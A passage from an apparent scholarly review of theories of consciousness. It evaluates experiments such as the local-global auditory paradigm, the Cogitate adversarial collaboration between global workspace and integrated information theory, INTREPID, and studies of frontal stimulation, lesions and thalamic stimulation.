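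It is also unclear where the two states arise. The analysis placed some of the late activity in frontal areas, but EEG locates activity poorly, and Sergent and colleagues acknowledge that all of it could have come from the temporal lobes. In that case, local loops would be enough for awareness, as in Lamme's theory. Sergent and colleagues propose that without a task, information spreads through a "global playground", which becomes a workspace when decision processes join in. So far, this revision only accommodates the missing P3b. It would gain independent support if recordings with better spatial precision found the vowel's identity in areas outside the hearing system.

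### Errors within a sequence and between sequences

Predictive accounts can also be tested with sounds that people hear clearly. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced the local-global paradigm, in which the same tone can fit one pattern and break another. Each trial has five short tones. The first four are identical, and the fifth is either the same or different. *Microdosing with psilocybin mushrooms* used 50-millisecond tones of 800 or 1,600 Hz with 100-millisecond gaps between them, so each sequence lasted about two-thirds of a second.

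A local violation is a fifth tone that differs from the four before it. A global violation is a sequence that differs from the usual one in that block of trials. If most sequences in a block end with a different tone, five identical tones are a global violation.

| Usual sequence in the block | Sequence on this trial | Local violation | Global violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | No | No |
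| AAAAA | AAAAB | Yes | Yes |
| AAAAB | AAAAB | Yes | No |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | No | Yes |

Experimenters measure the local effect by comparing all sequences that end in a different tone with all those that don't. They measure the global effect by comparing rare sequences with common ones. Each comparison includes both kinds of block, so the effect of the other violation cancels out.

Bekinschtein and colleagues found that local violations caused an early response in the auditory cortex, even when people were busy with a visual task. Global violations caused a late response across much of the brain, but only in people who were attentive and aware of the violations. Among eight patients who could not communicate, only those doctors had judged conscious by other means showed the global effect. Marti, Thibault and Dehaene (*How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*,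 2014) later used magnetic recordings and found that visual distraction did not change the local response at 100 to 130 milliseconds.

Pupil measurements give a similar result to EEG. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* reports that people's pupils widened after global violations but not after local ones. When people weren't told to look for a rule, only those who discovered it themselves showed this response. A missing global effect is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unconscious, since healthy listeners who don't notice the rule also lack the effect.

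If the local response is a prediction error, the brain can register such errors while a person is distracted or unconscious, so an error alone is not enough for awareness. The unconscious patients are stronger evidence for this than the distracted listeners, who may have heard the odd tone briefly. But the auditory cortex could respond to the odd tone without predicting anything, because neurons grow less responsive to a repeated tone and a new tone excites neurons that haven't adapted. In 2015, Mélanie Strauss and colleagues found that the global effect vanished during sleep and some of the local response remained, but without the peak that they attributed to prediction error. A mismatch response that persists therefore doesn't always mean that the brain is still predicting.

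Predictive theorists can reply, as some did to the amusia example, that only the higher levels matter. *Exploring electrophysiological markers of auditory predictive processes and pathological ageing* describes the task as a measure of prediction errors at two levels, one automatic and one dependent on attention, which suits this reply. But to learn the global rule, a listener has to compare whole sequences over many seconds. If that requires awareness, registering global errors is a result of awareness, not its cause. Workspace theorists expect the same result because they think the workspace is what keeps information available for that long. In 2015 Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported global effects in some comatose patients, which would count against both explanations, though critics replied that simpler statistics of the sounds could have caused the effects.

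Another reply is that distraction lowers the precision of sounds, so errors occur but have little influence. In predictive coding, however, lower precision means a weaker error signal, and the early response that Marti and colleagues recorded did not weaken. A defender could say that looking at a screen reduces precision only later in processing, after the early auditory areas. To test this, experimenters could make the tones less regular in pitch, which lowers their reliability directly, and check whether awareness of the violations falls along with the late response but not the early one.

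### Crossing two factors

Awareness, attention, expectation and reward usually change together, so some experimenters set two of them at two levels each and test all four combinations. This shows how each one affects brain activity when the other stays the same.

Valentin Wyart and Catherine Tallon-Baudry compared how attention and awareness affect brain activity in a 2008 experiment. People directed their attention towards or away from faint stimuli that they saw about half the time, while magnetic sensors recorded their brain activity. Seen stimuli increased fast oscillations over the visual cortex on the side opposite the stimulus, whether or not people had attended to them. Attention changed oscillations at a higher frequency, whether or not people saw the stimulus. People saw attended stimuli only slightly more often than unattended ones.

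This fits Graziano's view that awareness follows attention closely but is a separate process. It is harder for Prinz to explain, because he would have to say that even the "unattended" stimuli got enough attention to be available to working memory. That is possible, because a cue shifts attention without reducing it to zero elsewhere.

In 2011 Masataka Watanabe and colleagues also varied attention and visibility independently, using continuous flash suppression to hide the target. They measured blood flow in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most visual signals. Attention had a large effect there, while visibility had almost none. If that is right, activity in this area is a poor sign of awareness. But two years later Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and David Heeger found that the changing patterns used in continuous flash suppression weakened the area's response to a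 target, much as lowering the target's contrast would. Attention and awareness may therefore be easier to separate in later visual areas than in the primary visual cortex.

In 2012, Peter Kok and colleagues varied attention and prediction independently, using visible patterns whose location people could often predict. Expecting a pattern made the response in early visual cortex smaller when people did not attend to it and larger when they did. The simplest form of precision weighting, in which attention multiplies all errors equally, cannot produce this reversal. If an expected pattern causes an error of 2 and an unexpected one an error of 5, doubling both gives 4 and 10, so the expected pattern still causes the smaller response. Explaining the reversal requires the extra assumption that people anticipate more precise information where they both attend and expect something. If attention then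 multiplied the expected pattern's error by 6 and still doubled the unexpected one's, the responses would be 12 and 10.

That assumption is plausible, and predictive theorists had suggested it beforehand. But in 2019 David Richter and Floris de Lange found nearly the opposite pattern with sequences of objects: expected objects caused smaller responses only when people attended to them. People could predict a location in one experiment and an object in the other, and the theory would be easier to test if it specified when each pattern should occur. Neither experiment measured awareness, so they are evidence about how attention and prediction interact, but not about which of them makes a stimulus reportable.

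Camile Correa and colleagues (2018) tested how awareness of a reward affects learning from it. People learned by trial and error which choices were rewarded, while visual masks made the reward feedback easier or harder to see. When the feedback was hard to see, people still learned, though less, and were more likely to repeat their previous choice whatever its outcome. EEG signals linked to learning and to repetition both changed with visibility.

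Here the reward was hard to see, whereas Skora and colleagues hid the symbols that predicted it. Learning was less impaired when the reward was masked, but people may have glimpsed it. A weaker signal could also explain the reduced learning without any role for awareness. If the brain misreads the feedback on 30% of trials, learning from those trials partly cancels learning from the rest, leaving 70% minus 30%, or 40%, of the normal effect. To separate awareness from signal quality, experimenters would need visible feedback that is wrong just as often.

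### The temporoparietal junction and control

Graziano expects part of the attention schema to lie in the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain. His laboratory had linked this area to awareness in an experiment meant to keep attention constant. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, Graziano responded to critics who doubted that attention had been the same with and without awareness. In *Attention, awareness, and the right temporoparietal junction*, Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues (2021) instead looked for activity linked to the control of attention.

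The laboratory repeated the flashing-ring task with participants in a brain scanner. The target line appeared on the likely side of the ring on 85% of trials. The 18 people who saw a red ring responded 12.7 milliseconds faster on that side, although they could not state the rule. The 17 people with a masked black ring responded only 0.9 milliseconds faster. The difference between the groups was 11.8 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.9, which would rarely happen by chance. The laboratory's earlier behavioural experiments had left this difference uncertain.

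When the target appeared on the unlikely side, the right temporoparietal junction became more active in people who saw the ring but not in those who did not, and the difference between the groups was significant. Wilterson and colleagues interpret this activity as the brain correcting a model of attention after its prediction failed. They argue that it was not a general response to rare events, because targets on the unlikely side were just as rare for people who did not see the ring. In the people who did not see it, two areas in the left hemisphere still distinguished likely from unlikely trials, so the masked ring had affected their brain activity.

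The activity could still reflect a failed prediction about the target rather than about attention. People who saw the ring had learned to expect the line on one side, and their faster responses show that they used this expectation. Those who did not see it had no expectation strong enough to affect their responses, so there may have been none strong enough for this area to correct. Workspace theory can also explain the missing expectation, as in the behavioural experiments. A response in this area would support Graziano if it occurred when attention went somewhere unexpected but the target appeared where the person expected it.

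### Frontal or posterior feedback

When frontal and visual areas are active together, either could be driving the other, or a third area could be driving both. Bandara, Rowe and Garrido (2025), in *Computational modelling shows evidence in support of both sensory and frontal theories*, used dynamic causal modelling to try to distinguish these possibilities. In this method, the researcher writes equations for how activity in each area affects the others, and a program finds the connection strengths that best reproduce the EEG. The program then scores each model by an estimate of free energy, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, as it does in the theory of how brains form beliefs.

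The data came from 30 people in an experiment by Juliet Shafto and Michael Pitts that had the same three phases as Pitts's experiment with the square. This time, jittering lines sometimes formed a face, and half the people did not notice it in the first phase. Bandara and colleagues left out the first-phase data from people who noticed the face.

An open-ended search over the connections supported neither workspace theory nor Lamme's theory. Awareness went with a stronger forward connection from a face-selective visual area to the prefrontal cortex, but with weaker feedback to early visual areas, which neither theory had predicted. The researchers then compared two models of how awareness changes the connections. One kept feedback from the prefrontal cortex constant, and the other kept feedback from the face area to early visual cortex constant. If one model fits worse, the connections it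 keeps constant are the more important ones.

The model without changes in frontal feedback had a probability of 47%, and the one without changes in posterior feedback had 53%. This favours frontal theories by a factor of only 1.13. Raising their probability from 50% to 95% would take about 25 independent experiments with the same result. A third model, with no change in any feedback, did much worse. The data therefore suggest that some feedback changes with awareness, but not which kind.

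Bandara and colleagues conclude that both kinds of feedback are necessary, but the comparison does not establish this. Each reduced model kept one kind of feedback, which may have been able to compensate for the missing one. The comparison did not include a model with both kinds, which would have to outperform both reduced models to show that both kinds are needed.

The recordings have weaknesses as well. No frontal area passed the standard statistical threshold, so the researchers chose one with a more lenient threshold. Dellert, Müller-Bardorff and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating the Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Task Relevance in Face Perception*, combined EEG with brain imaging in a similar task and, as Bandara and colleagues report, also found strong activity in visual areas and little in frontal ones. Small average responses may hide finer patterns. In a masking experiment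 by Elham Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues, average frontal activity vanished when people had nothing to report, but a classifier could still tell from its pattern whether they had seen the stimulus. (Recordings by the Cogitate Consortium, a joint test by rival theorists, also gave mixed results for frontal cortex.)

In the face experiment, the unaware phase always came first, so awareness also came with more practice and expectation. Nartker and colleagues' results suggest that some people who denied noticing the face may have taken in something about it. Either problem could mean that the difference between the aware and unaware conditions reflects something other than awareness.

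Model comparison still improves on correlation by making researchers state the direction of each influence and by measuring how much worse the explanation becomes without it. It can also show, as here, that the data are insufficient to choose between the models, whereas frontal activity alone might have looked like support for workspace theory. But removing a connection from a model shows only whether the remaining connections can reproduce the recordings. Testing whether a person would still see the face without frontal feedback requires experiments that disrupt that feedback directly, for instance by stimulating the same regions.

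## Tests designed jointly by rival theorists

In the face experiment, Bandara and colleagues had to choose a frontal area after seeing the data, using a lenient threshold. In an adversarial collaboration, proponents of rival theories agree beforehand on such choices and on what each result would mean. The best-known example in this field is Cogitate, which tested workspace theory against integrated information theory. The project grew out of a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, according to its website, ARC-COGITATE. The first results appeared in *Nature* seven years later.

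### Pictures that everyone could see

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues report an experiment in which 256 people looked at clear, high-contrast pictures. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans, which measure blood flow in the brain, 102 had magnetic recordings (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

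The pictures were faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols. Each was shown facing left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks participants pressed a button when they saw a particular face or a particular object, which made all faces and objects relevant to the task and all letters and symbols irrelevant. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a symbol, so letters and symbols were relevant and faces and objects were not. Orientation and duration never mattered to the task. Participants caught about 97% of the targets.

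Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They refined their methods on a third of the fMRI and MEG recordings, fixed the final plan in December 2022, and tested the predictions on the rest. The proponents had to specify which brain regions their predictions covered, because earlier statements of both theories were vague about this.

The experiment tested whether the brain activity that each theory requires for a conscious experience occurs when someone is having one. Everyone could see the pictures, so the experiment did not compare seen with missed stimuli, and a missing signal is hard to attribute to a weak stimulus. Finding the signal is less informative, because it might be ordinary visual processing that happens with or without awareness.

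### Three predictions and their results

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content? | Predicted: frontal areas carry category and orientation. Found: category, but almost no orientation | Predicted: areas at the back carry it best, and frontal areas add nothing. Found: yes |
| How does the content last? | Predicted: a frontal burst when the picture appears and another when it goes. Found: only the first | Predicted: activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. Found: yes for some content, but not orientation |
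| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted: frontal and visual areas, briefly. Found: no, by the agreed measure | Predicted: early and later visual areas, throughout. Found: no |

Ferrante and colleagues trained a classifier to tell faces from objects in one task condition and tested it in the other, so it could not succeed just by detecting the task. Using recordings from electrodes inside the skull, it was right more than 95% of the time for areas at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time for frontal areas (chance was 50%). For the orientation of faces, accuracy was about 95% at the back of the brain (chance was 33%), while frontal electrodes gave no reliable information. Accuracy with MEG was 35% for frontal areas, and even that may have been due to signal leaking from further back. No method identified from frontal recordings which individual face or object people were looking at.

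**Duration.** Workspace theory predicts that a picture will ignite the frontal part of the workspace 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it appears. The content should then stay in a silent form until the picture disappears and the blank screen causes a second ignition. Of the 655 frontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis found the pair in 10 electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern. If electrodes were independent and the analysis never missed a case, finding none in 655 would put the true share of frontal electrodes with the pair below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Electrodes in the same patient are not independent, so the real limit is higher, but the prediction still clearly failed.

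Integrated information theory did better here. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, but in only 25 of the 657 electrodes there and only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

**Synchrony.** The agreed measure, pairwise phase consistency, looks at how far one area's oscillation lags behind another's. If $\theta_j$ is the lag on trial $j$, the measure averages over all pairs of the $N$ trials:

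$$\text{PPC} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k)$$

Lags of 80, 90 and 100 degrees give a score of 0.97, while unrelated lags give about zero over many trials. However, two areas can score highly without communicating. If a picture triggers a response in each area after a fixed delay, the lag between them will be the same every time. Such responses accounted for most of the synchrony that Ferrante and colleagues found, which was also brief and limited to frequencies below 25 Hz.

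They then tried a second measure, based on whether activity in two areas grows and shrinks together. In the electrode data, the results fitted workspace theory's prediction, while the links with early visual cortex were too brief to fit integrated information theory's. But they added this measure only after the agreed one had failed, and they had 472 electrodes in frontal cortex and only 12 in early visual cortex. The result justifies another test but does not count as a success for workspace theory.

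The consortium named the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory and the missing second ignition as the most substantial challenge to workspace theory. It did not declare a winner, and it noted that the confirmed predictions also fit other theories, which limits how much they support either one. For example, Lamme would expect lasting activity in visual areas while a picture is on the screen, and so would a workspace theorist who considered that activity unconscious.

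### Replies that the proponents could have made earlier

Both sides published replies. A reply is more convincing if it depends on something nobody could have known when the plan was fixed. Objections to a design feature that both sides had approved should have been raised at that time.

Dehaene defends workspace theory mainly by arguing that participants probably stopped thinking about each picture before it disappeared. The disappearance carried no useful information, so they may never have attended to it, and an unattended event should not ignite the workspace. He also doubts that they were aware of orientation, which was never relevant to their task.

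This could be true. Workspace theorists have long said that people can miss a visible event when they attend elsewhere. But when Dehaene predicted a response to the disappearance, he knew the design, including that the disappearance would be irrelevant. Both sides had also agreed to assume that people would consciously see each picture throughout. The reply therefore depends on dropping that assumption after the result, and it needs a new test to support it. Dehaene suggests one in which the object slides behind a screen instead of vanishing, so that people have a reason to notice. He also wants participants to report how long they were aware of each image.

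His second reply is that neurons coding different content are mixed closely together in frontal cortex, so an electrode pooling tens of thousands of them would blur the code. This reasonably explains the missing information about orientation and identity, though he knew the recording methods beforehand too. It explains the missing second ignition much less well. Overall activation was the plan's main measure at that point because content would be hard to read, and that activation did not appear, even though the same frontal areas had responded strongly when the pictures came on.

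Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, replying for integrated information theory, accepted that the results did not support their synchrony prediction but questioned whether the data could test it, because too few electrodes were in early visual cortex. This is the best reply from either side, since doctors place electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them and the shortage became clear only during data collection. Boly and colleagues also objected that the consortium had relaxed a rule, in the plan both sides had agreed, that only electrodes with lasting activity would count. Ferrante and colleagues answer that using only activated electrodes gave similar results, although it would have left even fewer to analyse.

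A third suggestion is that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, points out that the plan's summary of pass and fail criteria did not restrict the frequency, but that the proponents later said their prediction concerned the gamma range, which is faster. It is therefore unclear from the documents whether low-frequency synchrony would have counted as a success. Counting it would not have helped the theory much in this experiment, because the low-frequency synchrony that appeared was brief and the theory required it to last.

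### What a success would have supported

Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's core (the mathematics of integrated information or the computation performed by a workspace) from its proposed location in the brain. They acknowledge that Cogitate tested the locations, so theorists could respond to a failed test by changing the location and keeping the core.

Chis-Ciure argues that this lets proponents claim support for the whole theory after a success, but blame an electrode, a frequency band or a brain region after a failure. He proposes that a success should count for a part of a theory only if the matching failure would have counted against that same part. For example, if the synchrony test had gone well for integrated information theory, its proponents could have claimed support for the mathematics under the plan, although nobody had agreed to give up the mathematics if the test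 went badly.

He finds the same asymmetry in Dehaene's reply. Dehaene said the experiment had not tested the mathematics of integrated information theory, but he treated the brief frontal activity as confirming the workspace account. He attributed the unfavourable results to limitations of the recordings and doubts about what participants experienced.

Chis-Ciure proposes writing down, for every possible outcome, which part of the theory it would affect. This takes little effort and would have prevented much of the argument over Cogitate. But it does not ensure that an experiment tests the theory's core claims. A cautious theorist could follow the rule honestly and still put only the claim about location at risk in every experiment, although the written record would show this.

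The distinction between a theory's core and its proposed location in the brain matters a lot for the accounts of awareness-like control compared here. The workspace is a way of making information available to many processes, and frontal cortex is one proposal for where much of this happens. Cogitate's first experiment did not block broadcasting or test whether people could use a picture for a new purpose. If participants could have reported a face's orientation when asked, workspace theorists need to explain how that information became available without a detectable frontal code. It could have been what Block calls "poised", ready for broadcast but not yet broadcast. That answer would bring the theory close to Prinz's, in which availability to working memory is enough.

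The relevance account offers another explanation, which is that frontal activity carried category because it mattered to the task in some blocks, and showed little or no sign of orientation or the end of the picture because neither ever mattered. Ferrante and colleagues found category in frontal activity even in blocks where it was irrelevant, but they could not fully rule out that people kept paying some attention to it. A follow-up could make orientation relevant in half of the blocks. If frontal activity then carried orientation only in those blocks, while people could still report it in the others, frontal activity would reflect what the task requires rather than everything that people can report. Nobody had registered the relevance account's prediction in advance, so the existing result does not count as support for the account.

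### Faces behind a video game

Dehaene complained that the first experiment had no unseen pictures to compare with the seen ones. The second experiment includes both. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* explains that participants play an absorbing video game while conspicuous pictures appear in the background. People miss some of the pictures because the game holds their attention, so the experimenters do not have to make them faint or mask them. The consortium registered separate plans for the fMRI and MEG recordings.

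This experiment seems to have appeared only in conference presentations so far. The most detailed results are in the abstract of a May 2026 poster, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, whose P3b finding was described earlier. Faces and objects appeared behind the game, and on a third of trials the game paused half a second after the picture appeared so that players could report whether they had seen anything. The researchers trained a classifier on the brain recordings from those trials, then used it to label the other two thirds, on which players weren't asked, as "seen" or "unseen".

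On trials with a question, awareness was associated with a negative wave at about 220 to 270 milliseconds. A second stage followed from about 320 to 550 milliseconds, with a negative wave over the front and centre of the head and a positive one over the back on both sides. Both stages also appeared in the trials the classifier had labelled. The poster suggests that the second stage may be necessary for awareness.

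The early wave fits Lamme's theory, and the second stage occurs roughly when workspace theorists expect ignition. If awareness requires the second stage, that would be a problem for a theory that places awareness entirely in early local feedback. But an average difference between seen and unseen trials cannot show whether either stage is necessary, whether the second stage is all-or-none, or whether distant areas share the picture's content.

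If the classifier learned to recognise "seen" trials partly by these two waves, it would label trials with large waves "seen", and the waves would then differ between the groups because of how it had sorted them. Even with pure noise, splitting random values at their median gives two halves whose averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations. Evidence from the labelled trials is much stronger if the classifier used one part of the signal and the researchers examined another.

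The absence of the P3b from the labelled trials is less open to this objection, although labelling mistakes would shrink any real difference in the P3b between seen and unseen trials. If half the pictures were seen and the classifier was right 75% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the P3b, each labelled group would contain both seen and unseen trials, and the difference would appear at half its real size. A large P3b should still be visible, but a small one could be missed.

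The experiment is also poorly suited to separating awareness from attention. A player who notices a face behind the game probably does so because some of her attention has moved to it, and that shift could produce a difference between seen and unseen trials. To test workspace theory against Prinz's, experimenters would need an independent measure of attention, such as how quickly the player responds to a game event near the face.

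### INTREPID: prediction against integrated information

A second collaboration, INTREPID, includes two of the predictive accounts. Friston leads for active inference, Pennartz for neurorepresentationalism and Tononi for integrated information theory, according to the University of Amsterdam's project description, *INTREPID*. All three co-wrote *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a review that compares the theories on what they try to explain, what kind of explanation they offer and which methods they endorse.

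They disagree about all of these to some extent. Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. Friston starts from how an organism infers the causes of its sensations and chooses what to do, and Pennartz starts from how the brain builds a rich survey of the present situation. One of them may think a brain recording explains an experience while another thinks it only accompanies the experience. Corcoran and colleagues also distinguish predictions that bear on a theory's core from those that depend on additional assumptions, a distinction that caused much trouble after Cogitate.

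*Integrated Information Theory (IIT) and Predictive Processing accounts of consciousness*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of a project it funds, mentions two disputes. One is about how the brain creates a sense of space, for instance around the blind spot, where the eye has no receptors. The other is whether inactive neurons can contribute to consciousness. Under integrated information theory they can, because what a neuron could do to its neighbours matters as well as what it is doing. A silent neuron that is able to fire therefore differs from one that an experimenter has disabled. A theory in which only the signals between neurons matter should predict no difference, since the neighbours receive nothing in either case. The planned experiments use optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, along with electrical recordings, imaging and behavioural tests.

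### Moving the eyes or moving the picture

The INTREPID study most relevant to these questions uses motion-induced blindness, in which a target seems to vanish. Robinson and colleagues plan two experiments with it. In the active condition, participants look towards the target after it vanishes, and an eye tracker records their eye movements. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the display replays that movement, so the retina receives much the same input.

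If the target returns sooner after an eye movement, as active inference predicts, something other than the image on the retina must have caused the earlier return. No results seem to have appeared yet.

The replay control leaves at least two other differences between the conditions. People usually shift their attention to a place just before they look there, so an attention theorist could predict the same early return without appealing to free energy. Unlike a passive viewer, someone who moves her own eyes can also anticipate how the image will shift.

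Robinson and colleagues treat these differences as part of active inference, not as flaws in the experiment. They say the active condition involves *richer* active inference, since a passive viewer can still shift her attention. This makes sense for a test against integrated information theory, but the experiment needs more conditions to show whether attention, expectation or the choice of an action brings the target back. One condition could use a cue to draw attention to the vanished target while the eyes stay still, and another could warn viewers when and where the display will move. If attention alone produced the whole advantage, Prinz and workspace theorists could explain the result as easily as Friston.

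### Comparing theories through a shared opponent

Neither Cogitate nor INTREPID tests workspace, attention, prediction and reward accounts against one another. Cogitate compares workspace theory with integrated information theory, and INTREPID compares integrated information theory with two predictive accounts. How well workspace theory and the predictive accounts do against integrated information theory may not be a sound basis for ranking them.

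Two theories can't be ranked by how strongly each was favoured over a third in separate experiments, because the ratios come from different data. Suppose Cogitate's results favoured workspace theory over integrated information theory by 3 to 1, and INTREPID's favoured active inference over integrated information theory by 6 to 1. Active inference would seem to lead workspace theory by 2 to 1. But suppose workspace theory would have predicted INTREPID's results as well as active inference did, while active inference would have predicted Cogitate's only as well as integrated information theory did. Over both sets of data, workspace theory would then lead integrated information theory by 18 to 1 and active inference would lead it by 6 to 1, so workspace theory would lead active inference by 3 to 1.

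Comparing the theories requires each of them to assign probabilities to the same results. INTREPID's planned Bayesian scheme requires this of its own three theories, but not of workspace theory. Whyte and Smith's model shows why this matters. It combines a workspace with active inference, so successes from either project could count in its favor.

A test of workspace theory against integrated information theory can also inform the other rivalries. The missing second ignition counts against workspace theory's account of how content lasts, regardless of what integrated information theory predicted. It should also make researchers more careful about treating frontal activity as a measure of access in experiments on attention or expectation. Because the Cogitate data are public, proponents of other accounts can check new predictions against them.

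For example, how unexpected a picture's end is depends on how long the picture has already lasted. If the three durations were equally common, the chance that a picture ended at half a second was one in three. If it was still there, the chance that it ended at one second was one in two, and a picture that lasted beyond that was certain to end at one and a half. The surprise of these endings, $-\ln p$, is 1.10, 0.69 and 0. A predictive theorist could therefore expect the visual areas that responded to the end of a picture to respond less after longer pictures. If a more sensitive method ever finds frontal responses to a picture's end, a theory in which every change of content causes the same full ignition gives no reason for them to shrink in this way. Neurons also adapt to a picture that stays on, so the test would need to compare the same duration in blocks where it was common and blocks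 where it was rare.

Reward is missing from both projects. Adding it to Cogitate's design would be fairly simple, because the experimenters could pay participants for spotting one category and later switch the payment to another. The old category should keep its advantage for a while under simple reward learning but lose it at once under active inference. Workspace theorists would have to state their prediction in advance. Getting proponents of four accounts to agree on what counts as awareness would be harder, since learning theorists have had little reason to measure it.

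## Interventions on brains: drugs, stimulation and lesions

Bandara and colleagues could delete frontal feedback from a model but not from a person. In people, electrical stimulation, drugs and injuries can only approximate such a deletion. If changing part of the brain this way changes awareness, that part has some influence on awareness, which a recording alone cannot establish. But every intervention changes more than one thing. A drug that weakens predictions may also make people drowsy, and drowsy people see, remember and report less.

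### Stimulating the frontal cortex

If the frontal cortex broadcasts what a person perceives, passing a current through it should disturb her perception. Researchers can test this in some epilepsy patients, who have electrodes implanted to find where their seizures start. They pass a small current between neighbouring contacts and ask the patient whether anything changed. Patients almost never report a change when the experimenter only pretends to switch on the current.

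*Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (Raccah, Block and Fox, 2021) reviewed decades of reports on brain stimulation. In data from 67 patients and 1,537 sites, stimulation had a noticeable effect up to 67% of the time in areas such as the primary visual cortex, but never at the front tip of the frontal lobes. There are only a handful of case reports for the lateral prefrontal cortex, which workspace theorists emphasise. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, stimulation produced smells, tastes, emotions or other sensations at 17% of sites, but it never changed what the patient saw.

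Most of these experiences were unrelated to what the patients were looking at. Stimulating a face area further back in the brain distorts how the patient sees the face in front of them. The one possible case of frontal stimulation doing this is a patient who said that the doctor's face had turned into other faces, but this patient had already seen similar faces while looking at the doctor's lab coat.

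This is a serious problem for the idea that the lateral frontal cortex holds a copy of what a person sees. Block argues in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that stimulation results also count against a weaker idea, in which the frontal cortex holds only pointers to information in sensory areas. On this view, moving a pointer should change what the patient is aware of.

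Lionel Naccache, Changeux, Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and Dehaene replied in 2021 with a commentary whose title states the opposite conclusion, that stimulation suggests an essential role for the prefrontal cortex. The best defence of workspace theory is probably that workspace neurons are spread over many areas, so a current at one site might affect only a few of them.

Suppose, in the ignition equation given earlier, that the current silences one in ten workspace neurons, so that the strength with which the rest excite one another drops from 10 to 9. A group that has already ignited stays at about 0.98 even without further input. But the input needed to ignite a group rises from 1.81 to 1.93, so a faint stimulus with an input of 1.9 would now go unseen. A patient would therefore notice nothing unusual when looking at her doctor, but would miss more faint patches when watching for them.

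On this defence, asking patients whether anything changed is a poor test of workspace theory. A fairer test would stimulate the frontal cortex during a threshold task, and Raccah and colleagues also recommend combining stimulation with experimental tasks. If detection didn't change, the defence would fail. It would help to know where the current's effects spread, and *High-resolution electrophysiological mapping of effective connectivity of lateral prefrontal cortex* (2025) maps that region's connections using 48,797 stimulation runs in 724 patients.

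Stimulating both sides of the brain may have a larger effect. *Impairment of consciousness induced by bilateral electrical stimulation of the frontal convexity* describes a patient who reliably lost consciousness when Quraishi, Benjamin and colleagues stimulated matching lateral frontal sites on both sides. But this was one patient, whose epilepsy already synchronised large frontal and parietal areas, and the current may have set off something like a brief seizure. Losing consciousness altogether also differs from losing awareness of one thing while staying awake.

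### Frontal damage and the threshold for seeing

Raccah and colleagues cite reports, going back to 1940, of patients who lost large parts of the frontal lobes without appearing any less conscious. More sensitive tests do reveal impairments. In 2009, Antoine Del Cul and colleagues showed masked digits to patients with prefrontal damage, who needed a longer gap between digit and mask to see the digit. The damage affected what patients said they saw more than how well they identified the digits.

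According to the calculation above, losing some workspace neurons should raise the threshold. But patients who became more cautious about saying "seen" would produce much the same result. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues found that damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy in a visual task, though not in a memory task. So frontal damage could change how people judge their own perception while leaving the perception itself mostly intact.

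Temporary disruption in healthy people has given mixed results. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported that magnetic pulses over the lateral prefrontal cortex made people's visibility ratings less accurate, but Daniel Bor and colleagues could not replicate this in 2017. *Access to consciousness of briefly presented visual events* reports that a weak current over the left side of this area changed how often people reported targets in an attentional blink task.

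The frontal cortex also affects arousal. In *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia*, animals took longer to wake when researchers inactivated the prefrontal cortex, but not when they inactivated the parietal cortex. A patient with frontal damage might therefore miss faint digits partly because she is less alert.

### Waking monkeys through the thalamus

Anaesthesia stops broadcasting, but it also stops many other brain processes. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* describes how the anaesthetic isoflurane, for example, directly activates neurons that promote sleep. Experimenters can restore some functions while the animal is still receiving the drug by stimulating the thalamus, which connects deep arousal systems with the cortex.

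In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated the central lateral thalamus of anaesthetised macaques 50 times a second. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved while the current was on. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* reproduces the study's arousal scores from before, during and after stimulation. The effect depends on frequency. *Thalamus and consciousness* reports that stimulating the same area in an awake monkey could cause lapses resembling absence seizures. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* (Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues, 2022) recommends such stimulation because the side effects of anaesthetics make drug experiments hard to interpret.

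These results fit workspace theory, but they don't separate the effects of broadcasting from those of arousal. According to *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness*, the central thalamus both relays arousal signals and sends signals widely across the cortex. Any theory that requires an awake cortex would therefore predict that stimulating the central thalamus helps.

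Tasserie and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, tried to separate arousal from access by playing local-global tone sequences to anaesthetised macaques. Thalamic stimulation restored the brain's response to rare sequences. In people, this response usually appears only if they are aware of the rule the sequences follow, so it is better evidence of awareness than open eyes are. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the study did not collect tone data under anaesthesia while stimulating the control site, so it cannot show that the restored response was specific to the central thalamus.

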